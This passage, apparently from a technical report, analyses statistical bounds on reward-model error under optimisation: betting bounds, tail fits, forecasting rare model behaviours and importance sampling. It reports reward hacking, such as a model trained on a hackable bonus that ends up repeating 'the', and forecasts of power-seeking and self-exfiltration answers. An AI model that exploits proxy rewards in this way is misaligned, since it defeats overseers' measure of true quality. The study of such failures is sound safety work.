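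If the gambler always stakes the maximum, the multiplier becomes (1 − X_i)/(1 − m), and the bound has a closed form:

M(λ) ≤ exp(λB)·[ 1 − (δ·Π(1 − X_i))^(1/n) ].

When all labelled errors are well below the cap, this is close to

M̂(λ) + exp(λB)·log(1/δ)/n.

A single labelled error at the cap would bankrupt this gambler and leave only the trivial bound exp(λB). Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend staking at most half or three quarters of the maximum, which raises the added amount from about 3/n of exp(λB) to about 6/n or 4/n, respectively. They also adjust the stakes to the data seen so far.

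The table compares the terms that contain the cap, as a share of exp(λB). For the empirical Bernstein bound it omits the variance term.

| Bound on the mean of exp(λe) | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 3.9% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.86% | 0.086% | 0.00086% |
| Betting, maximum stake | 0.30% | 0.030% | 0.00030% |

The last row reflects the rule of three again, since after 10,000 clean labels up to 3 outputs in 10,000 could have an error at the cap. The betting bound adds what such outputs would contribute to M(λ). This bound can't be improved much, because by the mixture argument any valid bound has to add at least exp(λB)/n in most samples.

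Betting bounds also let the developers compute the bound after every label and stop as soon as it is low enough, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the gambler's wealth ever crosses the threshold. With a Hoeffding or Maurer–Pontil bound for fixed n, stopping this way invalidates the confidence level.

### Choosing λ after seeing the labels

With 10,000 labels, the maximum-stake bound limits the mean error to 7.6 points at λ = 2.5, the best value for Gaussian errors. At λ = 0.75, the limit is 3.4 points. A smaller λ is better here because the reduction in exp(λB) outweighs the increase in K/λ. The developers will want to try several values and report the lowest limit.

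But each bound is valid with 95% confidence only at a λ that the developers fixed in advance. If they try 20 values and keep the best, the reported limit may be wrong whenever any of the 20 bounds is too low. The probability of this can be as high as 20δ, which equals 1 for δ = 0.05, so there is no guarantee. The bounds at neighbouring values of λ tend to fail on the same samples, so the probability is usually much lower, but the developers can't rely on that without a proof.

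One remedy is to choose λ from a separate pilot sample and leave the pilot labels out of the bound. Another is a union bound, in which the developers write down a grid of k values of λ before labelling and use δ/k in place of δ at each, as Maurer and Pontil do for a finite set of functions. This raises the limit only slightly, since δ enters through log(1/δ). With 20 values, that logarithm rises from 3.0 to 6.0, and the limit rises from 3.4 points to about 3.7.

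The grid has to include every λ that the search could have reached. *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* (Catoni, 2009) makes this point about choosing 10 parameters out of 100. A step-by-step search computes only about 1,000 estimates, but the union bound has to cover all 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of parameters it could have ended at. Likewise, developers who look for the best λ by trying five values, choosing each based on the previous results, need to correct for more than five values.

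A confidence band on the whole distribution makes the choice of λ free. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of outputs whose error is at most t is no lower than the share in the sample minus

ε = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

for all t at once. This is the one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The statistician T. W. Anderson used such bands to bound the mean of a capped variable. To find the largest M(λ) that the band allows, remove a share ε of the sample from its lower end and put it at the cap:

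M(λ) ≤ (1/n)·Σ exp(λe_i) over the remaining labels + ε·exp(λB).

With 10,000 labels, ε is 1.2%, so the developers drop the 122 lowest errors and add 122 errors of 10 points. The band does not involve λ, so if it contains the true distribution, the bound holds for every λ. This bound is never higher than the Hoeffding bound, which adds the same amount at the cap without removing anything.

Putting 1.2% of the outputs at the cap is still far too pessimistic when no label is near it. The developers can tighten the bound by splitting δ between two statements. The first is the band at confidence 1 − δ/2, with ε = 1.4%. The second is that at most log(2/δ)/n of the outputs, or 3.7 in 10,000, have an error above the largest labelled one. They then need to put only those 3.7 in 10,000 at the cap, and can put the rest of the 1.4% at the largest labelled error. For Gaussian errors, that error is about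 3.1 points in a typical sample of 10,000. This lowers the limit on the mean error from about 6.1 points to 3.6, and the limit still holds for every λ at once.

### A bound on a higher moment

Some robust estimators of a mean need no cap. Median-of-means divides the sample into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. Catoni's estimator passes each observation through a function that grows only logarithmically for large values, which limits the influence of any single observation. If the variance of the variable is at most v, Catoni's estimate is within roughly √(2v·log(1/ε)/n) of the true mean with probability 1 − 2ε, which is nearly as good as the ordinary average for Gaussian data. Median-of-means has a guarantee of the same form with a larger constant.

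The variance bound has to come from outside the sample. Catoni writes that without a prior bound on the variance or the kurtosis, an estimator can still adapt to the unknown variance, but the user can't compute a confidence interval. Since the variance of exp(λe) depends on M(2λ), the developers have to bound M(2λ) before they can bound M(λ). To estimate M(2λ) the same way, they need a bound on M(4λ), and each further step depends on rarer errors.

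Suppose that someone does guarantee that M(5) is at most 2,981, its value for Gaussian errors. With 10,000 labels, Catoni's bound at λ = 2.5 is then about 1.5 above the true M(λ) of 7.4, and the limit on the mean error is 1.7 points. This is an excellent result, but most of it comes from the assumption. A bound on M(5) is already a bound on Λ(5), and entering it directly into the change-of-measure bound gives

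(8 + 2)/5 = 2.0 points

without any labels. The 10,000 labels reduce the limit by only 0.3 points.

The kurtosis of exp(λe), its fourth central moment divided by the square of its variance, depends on M(4λ), so assuming a bound on it is a stronger demand than its lack of units may make it appear. With Gaussian errors at λ = 2.5, the kurtosis is about 9 million, and Catoni's theorem for bounded kurtosis applies only with more than 50 million labels.

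Developers can't use the sample variance instead, because it is too low when the sample lacks large errors. Robust estimators also make the plug-in estimate's bias worse. They limit the influence of a few extreme observations, but M(λ) depends largely on those observations. When the distribution of exp(λe) is very skewed, most group averages fall below M(λ), so their median does too.

Another kind of assumption is that the true distribution lies within a given distance r of the sample. Sadana and colleagues consider Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving a share η of the outputs by D points adds η·D^p to the pth power of the order-p distance. Because exp(λD) grows faster than any power of D, moving a tiny share very far can make M(λ) arbitrarily large while barely changing the distance. The worst case is therefore infinite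 for every finite p. It is finite for p = ∞, where no output may move by more than r points, and the limit on the mean error then rises by r. Assuming a p = ∞ distance of at most r therefore caps the error at r above the largest labelled one.

### An assumed sub-Gaussian constant

The last assumption is Mroueh's sub-Gaussian condition, that the log-MGF of e − μ is at most λ²s²/2 for every λ. The limit on the mean error is then μ + s√(2K), with no cap to justify. The limit's reliability depends on the choice of s, and the sample standard deviation is a convenient but risky choice.

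The smallest valid s² is never below the variance. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows that for several common families, including Bernoulli, beta and triangular variables, the two are equal only if the distribution is symmetric. Proxy errors with a rare, large overrating are far from symmetric. For an error that is B with probability p and zero otherwise, the smallest constant is

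s² = B² · (1 − 2p) / (2 log((1 − p)/p)).

Kearns and Saul published this result in 1998. *The Kearns-Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions* (Schlemm, 2014) gives a direct proof, and *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) derives the result as a limiting case of the beta distribution.

If B = 10 and p = 0.0003, the highest error probability that 10,000 clean labels do not rule out, the variance is 0.030 and the smallest valid s² is 6.2, about 205 times as large. At K = 2, using the standard deviation of 0.17 points would give a limit of 0.35 points. The true limit is 3.2 points, because a policy within the budget can make this error in 32% of its outputs. The smallest valid s² gives a limit of 5.0 points. A developer who used the variance instead would report a limit about nine times too low, even if they knew the variance exactly.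 If they estimated it from 10,000 labels, they would find no large error in about one sample in twenty and estimate a variance of zero.

The ratio of s² to the variance grows as the error becomes rarer, because the variance shrinks in proportion to p while s² shrinks only like 1/log(1/p). At p = 10⁻⁶, the smallest valid s² is still 3.6, which is 36,000 times the variance.

The valid constant is looser than necessary at K = 2 because it has to work for every λ. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) identifies the λ that determines it as 2 log((1 − p)/p)/B, where tilting exchanges the probabilities of the two values and the rare error becomes the common one. In the example this λ is 1.6, which corresponds to a budget of 8.1 nats. If the developers need the inequality only up to a smaller λ, the largest λ in that range determines the constant. At K = 2 the best λ is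 0.74, and a constant of 1.4 is enough up to that value and reproduces the true limit of 3.2 points.

The Kearns–Saul formula also gives a valid constant for any error with a known range and mean. B is then the length of the range, and p is the mean's distance from the lower end as a fraction of that length. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out that this improves on Hoeffding's inequality unless the mean is exactly in the middle of the range. The summariser's mean error of zero is in the middle of its range from −10 to 10, so its developers gain nothing over Hoeffding's inequality.

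### Where a cap comes from

For developers who want to use their labels, a cap is the most practical of these assumptions, since they can sometimes justify it without studying the tail. The largest labelled error is not a cap, because a new sample will often contain a larger one. A valid cap follows from two limits,

B = (highest possible proxy reward) − (lowest possible true reward),

and clipping the reward model's output sets only the first.

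The developers can clip the score below 10, for example at 8. If they train on the clipped score, the cap for the summariser falls to 8 points, and with 10,000 labels the maximum-stake bound gives a limit of 2.8 points instead of 3.4. However, outputs that would have scored 8 and 10 then receive the same score in training.

The unclipped proxy also gives some information about the tail. If the true reward is at least 0, an error above 9 requires a proxy reward above 9. The reward model can easily score millions of unlabelled outputs, and if only one in 100,000 scores above 9, errors above 9 are at least that rare. The developers then don't have to assume that 3 in 10,000 outputs have errors at the cap.

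These bounds assume that the true reward has a minimum. Some tasks have one by definition. If a program earns 1 for passing a complete set of tests and 0 otherwise, and the proxy is a predicted probability of passing, no error exceeds 1. In other cases, developers can create a minimum by limiting what an output can do. An agent that makes purchases from an account holding 100 dollars can't lose more than 100 dollars, as long as the same limit applies when the optimised policy runs and money is the only thing at stake.

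The expert's lowest score, 0, may be too high for catastrophic outcomes. Suppose the worst summary, the one with a fatal dose, deserves −90. The cap B is then 100 points, and with the same 10,000 labels, none of which shows such an error, the upper limit on the mean error rises from 3.4 points to about 32. If nobody can say how bad the worst outcome is, B is unknown, and there is a finite limit only for error measured against the 0-to-10 score the expert records.

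## Fitting the tail and extrapolating from it

Developers who can't justify a cap can still estimate Λ(λ) by fitting a formula to the largest labelled errors and assuming that it also describes errors beyond the sample. Unlike the plug-in estimate, the fitted tail gives some probability to errors larger than any the expert has seen. The estimate is not a guarantee, because no confidence level accounts for the choice of formula.

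### A model for the largest errors

The developers pick a threshold u that only a small fraction p_u of the errors exceed, and look at the excess X, the amount by which an error exceeds u. By a theorem of extreme value theory, for most common distributions and a high enough threshold, X approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

Pr(X > x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β is a scale and ξ is the shape parameter. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−x/β). The moment-generating function is then

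M(λ) = (contribution of errors up to u) + p_u · exp(λu) · E[exp(λX)].

The sample gives everything except the last factor, which comes from the fit and depends mainly on the sign of ξ. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law and the factor is infinite for every positive λ. If ξ is zero, the factor is 1/(1 − λβ) for λ < 1/β and infinite for λ ≥ 1/β. If ξ is negative, no error can exceed u + β/|ξ|, so M(λ) is finite for every λ, but only because the fit imposes a cap that the developers couldn't justify.

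For ξ near zero, the maximum-likelihood estimate from k excesses has a standard error of about 1/√k, or 0.045 with 500 excesses. Suppose the expert has labelled 10,000 summaries, 500 errors exceed the threshold of 1.3 points, by 0.33 points on average, and the estimate of ξ is zero. The 95% interval for ξ is then −0.09 to 0.09. The table assumes that the mean excess is fixed and that errors below the threshold are distributed like the Gaussian ones with σ = 0.8.

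| Shape ξ | M(λ) under the fit | Limit at K = 2 (points) | Limit at K = 8 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.09 | finite for every λ, with a largest error of 5.4 points | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 0 | finite for λ below 3.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.09 | infinite for every positive λ | none | none |

If the developers know that no error exceeds 10 points, they can cut the power law off there, and its limits become 1.9 points at K = 2 and 5.5 points at K = 8. The choice of shape then matters little at K = 2, but at K = 8 it changes the limit by more than two points, even though the 500 excesses are compatible with all three shapes.

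More labels reduce the standard error of the shape estimate slowly. A standard error of 0.01 takes 10,000 excesses, which at this threshold means 200,000 labels. Even then, if the true shape is zero, the interval will usually contain some positive values, each of which makes M(λ) infinite.

Even a shape of exactly zero does not determine whether M(λ) is finite. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that Gaussian and lognormal tails both have a limiting shape of zero. M(λ) is always finite for a Gaussian but infinite at every positive λ for a lognormal. A finite-sample fit can also imply a cap on the error that does not exist. For Gaussian errors with σ = 0.8, matching the mean and variance of the largest 5% gives a shape of about −0.13 and a cap of 4.2 points.

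### Hill estimates and quantile plots

The Hill estimator measures the shape on the assumption that the tail is a power law. Sort the errors from largest to smallest, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, choose a number k, and compute

ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(x_i / x_(k+1)), summed over the k largest errors.

If the largest errors are 6, 4, 3 and 2 points and k = 3, the logarithms of 6/2, 4/2 and 3/2 are 1.10, 0.69 and 0.41, and the estimate is their average, 0.73. A large k brings in ordinary errors that don't follow the power law, while a small k leaves too few data points. Analysts therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch.

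The formula can't return a negative value, so it gives a positive shape even for light tails. For mean-zero Gaussian errors, the estimate from the largest 500 of 10,000 is about 0.21, and from the largest 50 about 0.11. A developer who relied on either value would wrongly conclude that M(λ) is infinite. The drift towards zero as k shrinks is the sign that something is wrong. The estimate also depends on where the scale has its zero, which is often arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 10 points to each of the four errors above lowers the estimate from 0.73 to 0.17.

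*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the Hill estimator on each prompt's reward scores to decide how aggressively to select the highest-scoring response. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and "heavy tail" in this paper means that many responses score close to 1. M(λ) is finite for any such score, however heavy its tail is by this definition.

A quantile plot shows how heavy a tail is without assuming a power law. It plots the sorted data against the values that a reference distribution would give at the same ranks, so data with the reference's shape fall on a straight line. If the reference is exponential, an upward bend indicates a tail heavier than exponential, and a downward bend indicates a lighter one. This judgment depends on the few points at the far end, which are also the noisiest.

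### The measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues applied these tools to two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. One set of inputs consisted of 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. For the other, the chat model Llama 7B-chat wrote 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens at temperature 1, each starting from five random tokens. (One sentence in the paper names Llama as the second scorer of the random sequences, but the results and captions name Starling.)

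Pythia's scores for random sequences and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were approximately Gaussian. For Llama's texts, the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill plot never settled, whereas a power law's would. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. Both a power law and Gaussian data can give an estimate of 0.20, and Kwa and colleagues judge the plot consistent with a light tail. They put more weight on the results for Llama's texts, since a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

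Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open-source reward models as approximately light-tailed on the kind of prompts the models were trained for, so they had to create heavy tails artificially to study them.

Random sampling reveals little about very rare texts, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for highly rated ones. Their algorithm, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly replaces tokens in a text to raise its score. After 1,000 iterations, the best text scored 2.24 on Starling, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Using that text in 1% of outputs would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats. The paper reports the gain in mean reward as 0.02571, but that comes from adding the two scores. Its formula requires subtracting them, which gives 0.019. The correction strengthens their point, since a Gaussian reward would allow a gain of 5.2 standard deviations for the same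 divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they don't rule out that a stronger method would find much higher scores.

All of these measurements concern the reward, but the change-of-measure bound needs the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues call a light-tailed reward a strong indication that the error is light-tailed. They acknowledge that a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could cancel, but consider this unusual. The inference works if the error is independent of the true reward, because a huge error would then show up as a huge score. They also say that independence probably fails in practice, and it fails badly for the dangerous errors. Suppose a reward model scores all summaries between 4 and 9, and gives a 7 to a summary with a fatal drug dose. If the true reward of that summary is −90, the error is 97 points, yet the histogram of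 scores shows nothing odd. This cancellation need not be unusual, since it happens whenever the reward model fails to penalize a catastrophic output.

Two further experiments show the consequences of misjudging the tail. In a simulation, Kwa and colleagues drew a true reward and an independent error, added them, and selected the draw with the highest sum from up to 65,536 draws. The true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error in most versions. With Gaussian errors, the true reward of the selected draw rose steadily with the number of draws. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it began to fall after about 100 to 1,000 draws in five of six versions. Selection from that many draws corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 3.6 to 5.9 nats. They also trained Pythia 1B on a reward to which they had added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Despite a KL penalty that adjusted towards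 a target, the model ended up repeating "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion.

### Correcting the plug-in estimate

If the developers are willing to assume a light tail, they can use it to repair the downward bias of the plug-in estimate. Sadana and colleagues do this for entropic risk, Λ(λ)/λ. In their insurance example, this is the smallest premium that the insurer can accept. For Gamma-distributed losses with shape 10 and scale 0.24, its exact value is

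−10 · log(1 − 0.24λ) / λ.

At λ = 2 this is 3.27, compared with a mean loss of 2.4. An insurer who relies on the plug-in estimate will typically charge too little, even with 500 past losses.

The bootstrap, the standard remedy for a biased estimate, fails here. It draws new samples from the original sample, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time, so no new sample can contain a loss larger than the largest one already observed. Resampling shows how far the estimate falls when some of the observed large losses drop out, but not how much too low it already was because the original sample missed still larger ones.

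Sadana and colleagues therefore draw the new samples from a fitted distribution. They use a mixture of Gaussians with weights π_y, means μ_y and standard deviations σ_y, for which

Λ(λ) = log Σ π_y · exp(λμ_y + λ²σ_y²/2).

Since they know this value exactly, they can draw many samples of the original size from the mixture, compute the plug-in estimate for each, and find the median amount by which these estimates fall short of the exact value. They then add that amount to the original estimate to correct it.

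The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the mixture reproduces the tail. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the mixture, is mainly sensitive to the bulk of the data. In a test where the true distribution was a two-component mixture, the correction from a maximum-likelihood fit was too small with samples of 1,000 to 500,000 draws. Sadana and colleagues propose two other ways to fit the mixture, both of which begin by dividing the data into groups.

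Their more compute-intensive method computes the entropic risk within each group, then adjusts the mixture by gradient descent until groups drawn from it have the same spread of entropic risks as the real groups. In the test, this correction shrank as the sample size grew, at about the same rate as the true bias.

The less demanding method uses only the largest loss in each group. It finds the Gaussian whose maximum over a group of that size has the same distribution as these losses. It gives this Gaussian half the weight and places the other half at a single point chosen to preserve the overall mean. This correction was generally too large, which is the safe direction for a limit on proxy error.

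They also compared their methods with existing ones on three investment projects whose losses were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random variable. Scaling the loss has the same effect on Λ as scaling λ. With 10,000 observations, the plug-in estimate, the bootstrap, median-of-means and the maximum-likelihood mixture were all well below the true value for the two riskier projects. Leave-one-out cross-validation was too high on average because a few estimates were enormous, but it was too low in over 75% of the 1,000 repetitions. The group-risk method removed much of the bias, and the group-maximum method again overestimated.

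Both comparisons favoured the methods because the data came from Gaussian mixtures, the same family that the methods fit. A Gaussian mixture has a finite M(λ) at every λ, so choosing it assumes that M(λ) is finite, which the shape parameter left open. The correction targets the median, so even when it works perfectly, the estimate is too low in half of all samples. Developers who want to underestimate less often have to add a margin, and its size again depends on the fitted tail.

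### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Extrapolating from the largest observations has had a larger test in a neighbouring problem. A developer may want to know how badly a language model will behave on the worst of 100,000 queries after testing it on 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This number is informative even when no sampled response shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

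ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that in the upper tail the logarithm of the fraction S of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score ψ gives −(log n + b)/a, the forecast for the worst of n queries. Every tenfold increase in n raises this forecast by the same amount.

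In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the behaviour of Claude models on 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They did the same for multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration, with up to 100,000 system prompts. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −log p lognormal. The table gives the mean absolute error in orders of magnitude.

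| Forecast quantity | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability (harmful information) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a threshold (harmful information) | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Fraction of system prompts above a threshold (misaligned actions) | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The log-normal fit does worse because typical queries determine its mean and standard deviation. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced its error by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.68 for the line. Fitting a Gaussian to all the labelled proxy errors and computing Λ(λ) from its variance has the same weakness. However, when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten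 multiple-choice questions into one score, the log-normal fit and the line performed about equally well.

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so these forecasts are useful mainly as warnings. The best results came from larger samples. With 900 queries and a forecast for 90,000, 86% of the line's forecasts about harmful information were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues warn that using ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are sampled, and that the sample may be too small to show the extreme tail. They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude and always drew both sets of queries from the same source. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method, but its unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as its evaluation set.

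Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the line on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. They defined the risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word, and fitted the line to samples of 44 prompts. For all eleven models, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest actual probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast at the median, with no consistent trend in model size.

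They trace such failures to the assumptions that the curve of scores against rarity stays straight as far out as the forecast reaches, and that the sample contains the kinds of prompt that produce the highest scores. If the curve bends upwards, the forecast is too low, and if it flattens, the forecast is too high. A kind of prompt that is absent from the sample but present in deployment always makes the forecast too low. With Jones and colleagues' fitting method, random variation in the ten highest scores also tends to make the forecast too high.

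Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. They train it to reduce the forecast's error, with a constraint against making it riskier. On the toxic prompts, a version that barely changed the model reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs. For proxy error, those scores would require many expert labels, which the developers lack.

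### What would have to hold for proxy error

To apply Jones and colleagues' method to proxy error, the developers would replace the elicitation score with the error itself and fit a line to the largest labelled errors. Finding the largest errors normally means labelling the whole sample, which takes an hour per summary. If the true reward is never below 0, the expert can skip some summaries, because the error can't exceed the proxy reward. For example, once ten labelled errors exceed 3 points, a summary with a proxy reward under 3 can't have one of the ten largest errors.

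The tail also has to be straight on a scale the developers choose in advance. Suppose one error in 100 exceeds 1.9 points and one in 1,000 exceeds 2.5. The table shows three ways to extrapolate from these two values to the value that one error in a million exceeds.

| The logarithm of the exceedance probability is linear in | One error in a million exceeds | M(λ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e² (Gaussian-like) | 3.8 points | finite for every λ |
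| e (exponential) | 4.3 points | finite for λ below 3.8 |
| log e (power law) | 5.7 points | infinite for every positive λ |

Jones and colleagues had some reason to expect a straight line in ψ, based on how language models' losses fall with training, and they could check it against 100,000 scores that took little compute. No comparable argument supports any of the three scales for proxy error.

M(λ) is also harder to estimate than the largest error among n outputs, because it depends on the entire tail. If the fit places all the errors that dominate M(λ) one point too low, Λ(λ) is too low by λ, and the limit on the mean error is too low by one point. A larger budget K requires the developers to extrapolate further. With Gaussian errors and K = 8, the errors that matter occur once in 32,000 outputs, so the developers must extrapolate from 1,000 labels by a factor of 32, which is within the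 range that Jones and colleagues tested. At K = 18 the factor is about a million, well outside that range.

It would be a mistake to apply a forecast of the reference policy's largest error to the optimised policy, even with a tiny KL budget. Schwarzer and Niekum construct two distributions with almost no KL divergence between them but very different extreme values. By their formula, a divergence of 0.00003 nats is enough to add 10 points to the level that one output in a million exceeds. The fitted tail has to be used to estimate M(λ), and the change-of-measure bound then accounts for the optimisation.

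The sample must also contain the kinds of summary with the largest errors, because the line describes only the kinds the expert has labelled.

The developers can partly check the fit by using a gold model in place of the expert. The gold model can label 100,000 summaries, so they can fit the tail to 1,000 of them and compare the resulting Λ(λ) with the plug-in estimate from all 100,000, at values of λ where the larger sample is reliable. If the two estimates disagree, the developers shouldn't trust the fit for that reward model. Even if they agree, the check misses errors that the proxy shares with the gold model.

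## Sampling where large errors are more likely

When every labelled output comes from the reference policy, most of the expert's time goes to summaries that contribute almost nothing to M(λ). Importance sampling uses that time better. The developers draw responses from a proposal, a second model that makes large errors more often, label those, and correct for the change with weights. If g(y|x) is the proposal's probability of a response, then

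M(λ) = E_g[ (π0(y|x) / g(y|x)) · exp(λe) ],

and the estimate is the average of the expression in brackets over the labelled outputs. Suppose the reference policy fabricates a result once in 10,000 summaries and the proposal does so once in 10. A sample of 1,000 from the proposal contains about 100 fabrications, each with a weight of about one thousandth.

The weights are easy to compute for language models. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the developers run both models over the finished summary and divide the reference policy's probability by the proposal's. These probabilities must account for the sampling settings. If a cut-off prevents the proposal from generating some texts that the reference policy can generate, the estimate leaves them out and is too low on average.

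The weight is also a product over tokens, so small discrepancies at each token accumulate over a long text, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Suppose the log ratio at each token varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, for reasons unrelated to the error. Over 300 tokens, the log weight then has a standard deviation of 1.7, which is tolerable. If the standard deviation per token is 0.3, that of the log weight is 5.2, and averaging out the weights alone takes about 730,000 outputs.

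A common way to keep the weights bounded is to draw a fraction α of the sample from the reference policy. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this to estimate very low failure rates on benchmarks that models have nearly solved. If the developers choose between the two models once per response, no weight exceeds 1/α. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. This limits each token's ratio to 1/α, but the limit on the weight of a 300-token response is α⁻³⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice.

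### The ideal proposal

The best proposal is the tilted distribution π_λ. The weight is then M(λ)/exp(λe), so every term in the average equals M(λ) exactly, and a single label would be enough. But to use it, the developers would need to know the error of every response before labelling it, and would need M(λ) to compute the weights.

The sample-size result of Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that any other proposal g requires roughly exp(KL(π_λ‖g)) labels. This is exp(K) when g is the reference policy and λ is the best one, so a proposal reduces the number of labels needed to the extent that it is closer to π_λ than the reference policy is. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses the cross-entropy method to approach its ideal proposal in rounds. Each round draws a sample and moves the proposal towards the failures in it.

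### Cheap scores as a guide

The developers can also tilt the reference policy by a score that costs little to compute. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, suggest this when the quantity of interest is expensive: bias the sampling with a cheaper quantity that correlates with it. If the score and the error are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the best tilt by the score leaves a divergence of

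KL(π_λ‖g) = K·(1 − ρ²).

The table gives the corresponding number of labels, exp(K(1 − ρ²)). As with the plug-in estimate, a reliable result takes several times more.

| Correlation of score and error | K = 8 | K = 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 66 million |
| 0.5 | 400 | 730,000 |
| 0.7 | 59 | 9,700 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 31 |

The proxy reward is the obvious score to try because it contains the error, but it also contains the true reward, which weakens its correlation with the error. If the true reward and the error are independent and have equal standard deviations, the correlation is 0.71. If the true reward's standard deviation is twice the error's, the correlation is only 0.45, because most highly rated summaries are rated highly for being good. The proxy reward therefore becomes less useful for finding the reward model's errors as the model improves.

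Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is another candidate. A score with a correlation of 0.36, the best rank correlation that Gleave and Irving found, would reduce the number of labels needed at K = 8 from 3,000 to about 1,100.

High proxy scores have a second use when the true reward can't fall below zero. Write R for the proxy reward and V for the true reward, so that e = R − V. The developers generate many summaries from the reference policy, score them all, and keep each one with probability exp(λ(R − 10)), which is at most 1 because the scores are clipped at 10. Then

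M(λ) = E_π0[exp(λR)] · E_kept[exp(−λV)].

Estimating the first factor requires only the reward model. The second factor is the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1, and the expert labels the kept summaries to estimate it. When the labels are clean, the betting bound from the capped case adds about 3/n times the first factor, instead of 3/n times exp(λB).

Suppose the scores are roughly Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.2. At λ = 1.1, the developers keep about 3% of the summaries, so they generate 340,000 to obtain 10,000 for the expert. With the same number of labels and the same confidence, the upper limit on the mean error at K = 2 falls from 3.4 points to about 2.5. This limit is guaranteed because a summary with a low score can't have a large error. If the worst summary deserves −90, low-scoring summaries can have large errors, and the advantage disappears.

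### Reaching the tilted distribution in steps

Λ(λ) can also be computed from ordinary means. The derivative of log M(t) is E_π0[e·exp(te)]/M(t), which is the mean error under the tilted distribution π_t. Since Λ(0) = 0,

Λ(λ) = ∫₀^λ E_{π_t}[e] dt.

Physicists call this method thermodynamic integration. For Gaussian errors with σ = 0.8, the mean error under π_t is 0.64t. At K = 8 the best λ is 5, so the mean rises linearly from 0 to 3.2 points as t goes from 0 to 5. The area under this line is Λ(5) = 8.

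This method is attractive because the average contains no exponential. Suppose the developers could label 100 independent draws from each of ten tilts spread evenly up to λ = 5. The standard error would be 0.08 points for each mean, 0.13 nats for the integral, and 0.03 points for the limit on the mean error. If all 1,000 labels came from the reference policy instead, the plug-in bound would be the largest error in the sample, typically 2.6 points when the true limit is 3.2. The ten-step approximation can also be made conservative. Because the mean error never decreases with t, using its value at the upper end of each step overestimates the integral, here by 0.8 nats.

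The difficulty is drawing from π_t. Dorman and colleagues do it with a Markov chain. They cut a text at a random token, generate a new ending with the model, and accept or reject the new version according to how the score changed. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, with a readability index as the score, and increased the tilt over ten stages in each direction. They then combined the samples from all tilts by solving a set of equations for the normalising constants, which are the values of the moment-generating function. With about as many generated tokens as in 4.2 million ordinary samples, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. In the far tail, doubling the length of the chains still changed some estimates by nearly 100%.

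Each step of such a chain requires scoring a new text, and Dorman and colleagues took millions of steps. That is feasible when a gold model does the scoring, but not when an expert needs an hour per summary.

### When the proposal misses a kind of error

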